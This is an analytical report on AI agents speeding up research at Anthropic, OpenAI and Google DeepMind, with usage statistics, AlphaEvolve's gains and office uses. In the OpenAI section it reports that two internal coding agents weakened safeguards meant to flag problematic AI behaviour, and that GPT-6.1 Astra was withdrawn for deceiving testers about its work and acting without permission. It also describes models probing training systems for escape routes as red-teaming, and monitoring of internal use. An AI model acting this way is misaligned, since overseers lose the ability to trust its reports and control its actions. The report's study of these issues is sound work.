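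The agents' first ideas were sensible, and the original authors recognised some of their own early approaches among them, but the agents tested these ideas poorly. They used small or artificial datasets and dropped each idea at the first bad result. The agent working on unreliable predictions ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left to design better tests, but it concluded that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work and spent the remaining time writing a paper arguing this. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

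The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults in their drafts as the human experts did. One agent's reviewer rejected its drafts ten times in a row. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, and neither started again with a new approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have got both papers rejected without review.

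Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This differs from what Epoch AI found, possibly because the two tasks rewarded different things. Epoch AI's agents had a score to beat and could raise their own by rerunning the same method, while a reviewer of a paper looks at the whole argument.

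Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were also co-authors of the study. The original papers took months, while the agents had six days. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But generous reviewers would probably have rejected the papers too, since their faults included conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. When the team gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, it made many of the same mistakes, though it found more realistic data. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

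### Scores, cheap trials and research taste

Claude did best when a computer could score each attempt. In the weak-to-strong experiment, an agent that tried a bad idea soon got a low score and could move on. Kirgis and colleagues' agents got written criticism instead. They could learn from it that their papers were poor, but not which new experiment would fix them. A reviewer might list a fatal flaw in the data alongside a dozen small complaints, and the agents tended to treat them all alike.

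An agent needs a score that reflects real improvement more than luck, and it has to be able to try many ideas. In the weak-to-strong experiment, each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could test many of them. Their rivals had also spent only a week on the problem. Epoch AI's agents had a score too, but they were compared with a published advance.

When tests are cheap, an agent can make up for poor judgment by trying more ideas. If one idea in 100 works and each costs $20 to test, a success costs $2,000 on average. A researcher whose ideas work twice as often saves $1,000 per success, which may be less than a day's pay. But if each test is a large training run costing $1 million, the same researcher saves $50 million per success. Anthropic is relying on cheap tests when it suggests that a large volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste.

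Research taste is judgment about which problems matter, which experiments are worth running, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. *rTaste* (2026) counts an experiment as useful only if its outcome isn't obvious beforehand and the researcher can predict it well enough to act on the prediction. Agents already seem to be good at part of research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and learn from the results when someone else has set the problem. The models described each experiment in words, and the same separate coding agent carried it out for every participant. Human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results.

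Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match the best expert's result. A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to match a result that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, had doubled only about every 15 months.

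These eight tasks all had a score and quick feedback, so they resemble the weak-to-strong problem more than an unpublished research question. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models that Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested, and might do better on their tasks. But it didn't have to choose what to work on in these eight. *IdeaTaste* (2026) covers more of that choice, comparing over 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers later published. The agents fell well short of the human research communities. They were better at finding the general directions that people would pursue than at turning them into specific approaches, which fits the sensible beginnings and poor follow-through that Kirgis and colleagues saw. However, the comparison penalises good ideas that nobody published, so it partly measures how well agents predict what will be popular.

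How much this weakness holds back a lab depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that big new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It adds that taste may turn out to be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving known scores. For now, people still direct the work at Anthropic. METR found in November that they used AI largely as a research assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

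## OpenAI: agents in the research organization

OpenAI has measured what its own researchers ask agents to do in their daily work, whereas most published trials of research agents, such as Epoch AI's, use projects set up for the trial. It published the first results on September 6, 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which Fortune called unusually granular. A follow-up on November 18, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, updated many of the figures.

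### The intern and the automated researcher

In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. The company defines an automated research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

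The automated researcher would have a broader job than the intern. An intern might test whether a data filter improves a model, while a researcher would presumably also decide that the filter was worth testing. OpenAI wants the researcher to advance deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, and alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. It would still work under human supervision. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described the eventual system as "a whole research lab in a data center", as Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

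OpenAI says its measurements show that it has reached the intern goal, but the definition of that goal doesn't say how often the system must succeed or how much direction a person may give. By October, agents working without help were completing 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so they were very unlikely to be reliable on tasks that take several days. That may still be enough to meet the goal, since human interns need help too.

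### Spending on agents

OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. At the start of 2026, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI values inference, the computing done when a model runs, at the prices customers pay.

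Both figures rose quickly in the autumn:

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |
| 90th percentile ÷ median | about 12 | about 7.5 | about 9.6 |

The September figure for the 90th percentile is calculated from OpenAI's statement that it rose 105% in October. OpenAI says the heaviest users are pulling further ahead, which is true in dollars, but their use was a larger multiple of the median in August than in October.

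The median researcher didn't necessarily give agents four times as much work in October as in August. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a switch to more expensive models can also raise the total, as can changes in how the models behave or in the software that connects them to their tools. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that the typical research employee's output had risen 124-fold since December. The number appears with other usage figures, so "output" almost certainly means text generated by agents. Such a large increase is possible because the typical researcher had barely used agents before.

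### What an agent-workday measures

OpenAI adds up the hours that its research organization's agents run and divides by eight to get agent-workdays. In mid-August, it counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

A ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock. Jungco notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) that the number may sound like three additional researchers for every human one.

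OpenAI isn't doing four times as much research, even though the agents' 3.1 days and the researcher's own day add up to about four. An agent may need ten minutes to write a program that would take a person all day. But if five agents each check a different explanation for the same bug, they log five times as many hours as one agent, though four of them may find nothing. People also spend part of their own workday directing agents and checking their work.

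In October, OpenAI's agents averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This isn't directly comparable with the 3.1. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) specifies that the new figure is per calendar day, which includes weekends, and that the rise began in May. If researchers work five days a week, it converts to about eight agent-workdays per human workday:

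5.7 × 7 / 5 ≈ 8

The increase since August is therefore probably larger than the increase between the two published numbers. The same conversion changes May's 0.5 to 0.7, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that, until June, agents ran for less time than people worked.

By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. OpenAI's September count included agents started by other agents, so a researcher running 16 may not have been managing each one directly.

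In a survey included in the November report, OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, and the alternative is to have no agents at all, the first answer implies that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. Staff may be reluctant to say they would part with colleagues, which would make this estimate too low. But a team that has reorganised its work around agents would suffer more from suddenly losing them than if it had never had them, which could make the estimate too high.

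The models' scores also rose far less sharply than usage. OpenAI tracks frontier models with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a gain of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This small difference may not reflect faster progress, because the two rates cover different periods and OpenAI's models score higher on its own version than on the original.

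### From writing code to technical help

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's task list for AI research and development. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents produced more in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

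OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which understates planning. A decision about what to study next may fit in a paragraph, while the code to carry it out can take thousands of lines. But interviews with OpenAI's staff also suggest that people still do most of this thinking. Pretraining researchers credited people with every main idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher said Codex had found key insights. Another had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

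The growth in technical help has changed where researchers go when something breaks. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and spent the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions each day in one of the main internal support channels. OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people.

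Researchers probably asked colleagues fewer questions because they were asking agents instead. They were running more experiments over the same period, which would normally lead to more questions. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a 72% success rate for the agents at answering technical questions. A wrong answer often does little harm here, because the researcher can try the suggested fix at once and still ask a colleague if it fails.

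### Success by length and type of task

OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But in the latest six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

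The November report uses an updated method and counts only tasks that agents completed without help. It found that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 13% in March, in addition to the rise to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks described earlier.

Agents succeed much more often when people step in. If more than half of the successes needed an intervention, the overall success rate was more than twice the unassisted rate. Given March's unassisted rate of 13%, more than 26% of four-to-eight-hour tasks would have succeeded. This estimate is rough because the two reports used different methods and covered different periods, but it shows why a researcher might delegate a task that the agent would probably fail to finish alone.

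Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better. Interpreting an ambiguous experiment is more likely to be left out of the count than fixing a crashed program, because it's much harder to tell whether the agent succeeded.

Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs. They completed without help only 35% of launches, 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models, and 25% of requests to write code for the inference and serving systems that run models for users. An agent can monitor a run by reading its logs and comparing them with normal ones, but serving code has to fit into a large system and run fast, and a mistake may show up only under heavy use.

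These differences make it harder to interpret the rise in success since March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 75% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of delegated tasks and coding makes up the rest, the average success rate rises from 35% to 55%, even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI did see monitoring and technical help grow between January and August, and agents do well at both. But researchers also delegated more complex work, which would tend to lower the success rate. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of these changes.

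The gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and in everyday work also seems to be widening. Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's results would predict.

### More experiments, but also more computing power

The number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Researchers were also using Codex more, which plausibly contributed to the increase. An agent can write the script for an experiment, run the experiment and restart it if it crashes, which leaves the researcher free to prepare another.

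However, OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over the same period. If a team's chips limit a researcher to ten experiments a week, doubling the chips lets the researcher run 20 of the same size, with or without an agent. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of agents from the effect of added computing power. It could compare researchers who had similar access to chips but used agents to different degrees, or track whether each person still ran more experiments after accounting for the growth in computing power.

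Agents and extra chips probably reinforce each other. Extra chips are of little use to a researcher who has no time to set up more experiments, and an agent that prepares 20 experiments doesn't help much if there are only enough chips to run ten. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

A higher count may also include experiments that weren't worth running. Some OpenAI researchers complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop", work that people had to review closely before they could scale it up. If an experiment takes almost no human time to start, a researcher has less reason to ask first whether the result will matter.

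### Where the chips went after the restrictions

A security incident in July 2026 led OpenAI to restrict how its researchers trained and ran its models. On July 20, it shut down a service used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on tasks. OpenAI soon restored the service with tighter controls, but the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

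On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions for its Astra models, which weren't yet on sale, because early evidence suggested that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply how large each part was to begin with. If A is the original allocation to Astra-class models and O the allocation to all others, then:

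0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

Out of every 100 chips, about 25 were used for Astra-class models and 75 for others. A week later, about 10 were used for Astra and 87 for other models, so the restrictions on Astra had hardly changed the total, which was roughly 98.

OpenAI concludes that researchers moved their chips to other work, and says colleagues reported doing this. But the figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning. Most of the Astra computing between July 20 and August 6 had been used to test the new safety and security measures, so some of the fall may have happened anyway as those tests finished.

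The research may have changed even though the chips stayed busy. Researchers presumably had reasons for choosing Astra, and an experiment on a weaker model may not answer the same question. Still, the shift suggests that restricting one model may not slow AI development overall, even if it limits the risks of working with that model, because the lab can use its chips on the next best project. The July shutdown, which affected a service that many projects shared, did reduce the total for a time.

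### Later changes

By November, OpenAI had turned some of its emergency measures into standing rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and that models must pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI also monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools. In August, it estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

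OpenAI also uses agents for some of its security work. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training systems so that staff can find weaknesses. But in October, the company disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reports.

OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again in the autumn and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both faults would be serious in a research agent, because a researcher running a dozen agents depends heavily on their reports.

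The number of workweeks OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, and the absolute increase was larger than in any other major research area. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other work. The count approximates where people directed their effort and is not a full record of their hours.

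## Google DeepMind: Gemini-based agents that speed up Gemini's training

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that an agent running on its Gemini models had cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%. The gain was small, but Google had traced how an improvement in one piece of code shortened the whole training run. Most figures from OpenAI and Anthropic measure how much work agents do, not how much sooner a training run finishes.

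### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve, the agent described by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaEvolve*, needs problems where a computer can score every attempt. The user supplies a complete program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluator, code that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. For a sorting program, the evaluator might check that the output is in order and measure how long the program takes.

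In each round, AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database to improve and a few others as examples, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. Gemini replies with edits, each listing the lines to replace and their replacements. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and the evaluator runs the result, usually on a small test first so that bad versions don't use much computing time. AlphaEvolve then adds the new version and its score to the database, so later rounds can build on it.

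*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with Gemini supplying the mutations and the evaluator determining which programs are fit. But the database also keeps some variety, because a slower program may contain an idea that proves useful later. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

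Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve's design mattered. On two mathematical problems, it did worse when Gemini had to start from the original program every time. On one of them, it also did worse with only a small model. So a better Gemini should make AlphaEvolve better. A self-improvement loop needs this, and it also needs AlphaEvolve to improve Gemini.

### Four uses inside Google

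Google first used AlphaEvolve to pack jobs into its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. Google's scheduler, Borg, gives each suitable machine a score and generally prefers the highest. AlphaEvolve found a new scoring formula:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms penalise a mismatch between c and m. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, because the job would take half of each. A machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free scores about −4.9, because the job would take half its processors but only an eighth of its memory. The formula therefore favours the first machine, which would have a balanced mix of free processors and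 memory left for the next job.

Google tested the formula in a simulator, on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't used, before introducing it everywhere. Later measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is strong evidence of a real gain, but the saving covers all of Google's computing, not only AI.

The 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers by splitting them into tiles. Tiles that are too small waste time moving data, and tiles that are too large don't fit in the chip's fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the grids, so engineers write rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve wrote its own rules and timed them on real chips, using half of a set of grid shapes collected from actual use. The researchers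 kept the other half for testing. AlphaEvolve's rules made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rules.

Amdahl's law explains how 23% became 1%. If the kernel does 1.23 times as much work in the same time, its running time falls by about 19%. For that to shorten the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it:

0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 0.05

Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore have saved only about 5%.

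AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues say that tuning a kernel this way took days instead of several months. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the accompanying announcement, says the manual work would have taken weeks. Either saving would be proportionally much larger than 1%, but it applies to a few specialists' work on one kind of task.

AlphaEvolve's other two internal uses did less for training. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But design software used later in the process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip may have been no better. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, a core operation in models like Gemini, by 32%. The model using that kernel was already serving users, so the speedup lowered the cost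 of running it.

### What ten gains of 1% add up to

AlphaEvolve closed a loop, because Gemini improved the process that produces the next Gemini. It was a weak loop. Suppose Google found ten such improvements in a row, each cutting the remaining training time by 1%:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

Ten successive 1% cuts in training time would shorten a 100-day run to about 90 days. Halving the training time would take 69 such cuts. Novikov and colleagues say that improvements take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. If each cut took three months, ten would take two and a half years and 69 would take more than 17 years.

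Each gain also happens only once. The faster kernel helps every later run that uses it, but it doesn't make the next kernel easier to speed up. Google could use the saved time to train Gemini for 1% longer, but that would hardly make Gemini a better engineer. Progress would accelerate only if each gain made the next one larger or quicker to find.

The gains may instead shrink. Engineers look first at the code that wastes the most time, and no rewrite can make code run faster than the chip allows. If the first gain were 1% and each later one were half the size of the one before, the total saving would stay under 2%, however long the loop ran.

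How much an agent can speed up training depends heavily on how efficient the code already is. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the agent's first year. Google selected customer successes for that review, and Klarna may have changed much more than one kernel. Still, Gemini's training code probably had less waste left to remove than Klarna's.

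When Google introduces a new chip or changes the design of its models, the old rules for choosing tiles may no longer work well, and AlphaEvolve can look for new ones. Some of that work only recovers efficiency that Google had on the previous chip. Better models should also find improvements that earlier ones missed, as happened with Claude in Anthropic's test of training code. An improved training method could bring a gain of far more than 1%, but testing one requires training models, which takes much longer than timing a kernel.

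In their 2025 paper, Novikov and colleagues proposed a stronger loop for later work. Google could train the next Gemini to directly produce solutions as good as the best ones AlphaEvolve finds after a long search. This would improve both Gemini and the version of AlphaEvolve built on it.

People also have to find suitable problems and write evaluators for them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evaluator that omits a constraint gives high scores to unusable programs. If this preparation causes most of the delay, a faster search won't help much.

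### Later uses, and a similar agent at Meta

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of TPUs. In two days, the agent also found better rules for what to discard from a full cache (a small store of quickly accessible data), which Google DeepMind says had previously taken people months of concerted effort. In Spanner, one of Google's databases, AlphaEvolve cut the amount of extra data written to storage by 20%. The review includes no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% reduction from 2025 remains the clearest measure of how much Gemini-based agents speed up Gemini's training.

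Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, wrote in the review that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google built it into its next TPUs. If he meant the circuit from 2025, the paper describes a more modest result, a simple rewrite that other software had also found. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, who manages AI products there. Google therefore now has a commercial reason to publicise such results.

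Meta also has an agent that writes kernels and improves them by running them. In one case study from *KernelEvolve* (2025), the agent combined a matrix multiplication with the step that follows it, so the intermediate results could stay in the chip's fast memory. An expert might think of this, but finding tile sizes that work for all the shapes used in production takes a lot of trial and error. The new kernels ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads, and development took hours instead of weeks. The system as a whole would speed up less, because these kernels account for only part of its running time (Amdahl's law).

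### The statements of November 2026

AlphaEvolve works on problems that people choose. In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, made two related claims, on separate occasions, about agents with a wider role.

The first came in an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, which moon.fm (2026) dates to November 19. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu said agents controlled part of the lab's computing power and used it to run experiments for the next Gemini. In Faisal's account, the agents choose the experiments, manage the budget and carry out the work. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) limits this to certain parts of the research process, where models test hypotheses, train test models and evaluate the results. It adds that Google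 plans to increase the agents' share of the computing power, but that no automatic process produces the next Gemini from start to finish.

The second claim was that advances in recursive self-improvement had produced Gemini's recent gains and sped up its releases. Kavukcuoglu made it in an interview that the Financial Times published at the end of November, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in quick succession. He also said that Google would keep human oversight, citing concerns about losing control as AI becomes more capable, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

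Kavukcuoglu offered little evidence for either claim. Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how much computing power the agents control or which experiments they run, Faisal notes. The interview didn't give the size of the improvement or describe the training process, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). Kavukcuoglu also attributed much of the progress to investments and bets the lab had made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden big change, as Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reported. Some of those bets may have been on agents, but others could have produced better models without them.

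Kavukcuoglu is well placed to know what the agents contribute, but Google has a reason to emphasise it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, has called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" (Efrati, *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*).

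The agents' computing budget is somewhat better evidence of their usefulness than the praise for their results, because computing power is scarce. Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai told Kantrowitz in *Sundar Pichai* that the company's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that Google could develop frontier models. Google probably wouldn't keep expanding the agents' share of computing power if their experiments were worthless. But a lab might also give agents a small share just to learn whether they could use it well.

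Kavukcuoglu uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for agents that help people develop the next model. Google doesn't claim to have met Anthropic's stricter definition, in which AI does this work without people.

### How much Google discloses

Google has published better evidence of a single improvement than OpenAI or Anthropic has. Novikov and colleagues gave the scheduling formula and reported its effect after Google adopted it. Neither Anthropic's training-code test nor OpenAI's count of experiments measures a gain in real use as directly.

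OpenAI and Anthropic have published more than Google about their agents' everyday work, such as OpenAI's success rates for each type of task and METR's study of Anthropic. Google's nearest equivalent is the data on its agents' success that Naam analysed.

In October 2024, Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That share covers all of Google's products, including search and advertising, so even a current figure wouldn't show how much agents contribute to Gemini's development.

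To support Kavukcuoglu's claims, Google could publish the agents' share of the computing power and their share of the improvements that went into the next Gemini, weighted by value. If the agents used 10% of the computing power and found 20% of the improvements, they would be using chips more productively than the lab's human researchers. If they found only 1%, Google would have done better to give most of those chips back to the researchers.

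## Legal, finance, recruiting and other office work

OpenAI's lawyers, finance staff and recruiters now use Codex, the same coding agent its engineers use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed Codex use up to June 11, 2026, and found that it had almost entirely replaced ChatGPT for work inside the company. The researchers all worked for OpenAI as employees or contractors.

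### How the researchers classified the work

Johnston and colleagues compared individual users, organizational users and OpenAI's own workers. Individual users have personal accounts, free or paid, while organizational users have accounts on business plans, usually through an employer. AI classifiers labelled the requests, and the researchers saw only the totals and didn't read anyone's messages.

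The main classifier sorts each request by the result the user wants, first into a broad category and then into a narrower one. A request to check a supplier's contract against company policy would count as a business workflow and then as legal and compliance work, even if Codex wrote a short program to search the contract.

A small OpenAI model estimated the length of each task by reading the conversation and judging how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need. By this measure, 25.6% of individual users gave Codex at least one task of eight hours or more in May 2026, up from 2.1% in December. But the estimates cover only 0.1% of individual accounts and no OpenAI staff, so they don't measure the length of the tasks that OpenAI's own lawyers gave Codex. The researchers tested the method on 1,000 programming puzzles, where its estimates correlated fairly well (0.65) with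 the fastest human times, but they didn't run a similar test on contracts or spreadsheets.

### The switch from ChatGPT to Codex

By June, 97.9% of OpenAI's staff used Codex, according to Punto Informatico's *Codex usato dal 97,9% dei dipendenti di OpenAI*. Codex also produced 99.8% of the staff's output tokens, the units of text that a model writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Outside the company, people used it far less:

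| June 2026 | Individual users | Organizational users | OpenAI staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | 97.9% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who ran several agents at once that week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |

A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring task, which colleagues can share.

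Codex's 99.8% share of tokens overstates how completely the typical employee switched, because heavy users dominate the total. Suppose one lawyer gets 1,000 tokens, all from ChatGPT, and a colleague gets 99,000, all from Codex. Codex has produced 99% of their combined tokens, but its average share across the two lawyers is 50%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex's share, averaged across people, was above 85% for the company's workers as a whole and also for its lawyers and recruiters.

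The average engineer at OpenAI had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025, and legal, finance and recruiting staff did so around April 2026. Legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January. Its share of their tokens rose slowly to about 20% by early April, then to about 75% within a month. OpenAI was running training sessions during this period. At a July event held by OpenAI (2026), Johnston said much of the functionality had existed for a long time, and that a department could switch quickly once it had an enthusiast and was willing to rethink how it worked. Customers' use of Codex supports this, since outside organizations could buy the same agent, yet it produced only 1.9% of their average legal user's tokens.

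Some of the switch from ChatGPT to Codex may have been people changing programs without delegating much more work. Overall, about 40% of exchanges in Codex used no outside tool and so may have been ordinary conversations, while 22% of exchanges in ChatGPT did use one. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which brought Codex's abilities to office tasks within ChatGPT's desktop app, so later comparisons of the two products will be less useful for measuring how much people delegate.

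### Finance: from a request to a report

In 2025, finance staff at Anthropic used the coding agent Claude Code to produce Excel reports. They described the data they needed in plain language, and the agent wrote the database queries, according to Chiang in *How Anthropic Teams Use Claude Code*. Anthropic interviewed its own "power users" for that document, so the example shows what the keenest employees could do, not what was typical.

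At OpenAI's July event, the data scientist Melanie Appleby demonstrated a longer task, a weekly update on the company's main business metrics. She asks Codex for the update with a one-sentence prompt. A skill gives it her team's definition of each metric and a list of datasets to trust. Codex then queries the data, compares the results with the previous week's, searches company files for experiments that might explain the changes, and writes a report with charts and a summary for Slack. In the demonstration, the report flagged a large fall in European revenue, so she asked Codex to investigate. She can also schedule the job for every Thursday morning.

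Appleby said such an update can take a data scientist one or two days, even with AI help. She still checks the data and considers whether Codex's explanations fit what the team knows. The explanations are probably harder to check than the numbers, because an experiment that ran in the same week as a fall in revenue didn't necessarily cause the fall.

In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) described an agent that processes signed customer contracts, including scans and phone photos with handwritten edits. OpenAI built it because the finance team's workload had grown from hundreds of contracts a month to more than a thousand in under six months, with only one new hire. Overnight, the agent extracts details such as start dates and billing terms into a table and marks unusual terms with an explanation and references. Finance staff check the results in the morning. OpenAI says this cut review time in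 half.

In May 2026, Anthropic published an account by Alice Fong, who prepares material for the company's board. The figures in a board presentation keep changing until the morning it goes out, and each change can make a sentence on another slide wrong. Claude now checks every number against a single source and looks for contradictions between slides. It also writes the first draft of Fong's monthly comparison of results with forecasts. She says Claude saves her 10 to 20 hours a week, but this is one user's estimate in a post promoting Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

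Fong's colleagues use Claude to match accounting records against bank statements and to write screening reports on three or four possible acquisitions a day. Anthropic will presumably buy few of these companies, so the main benefit may be ruling out the others sooner.

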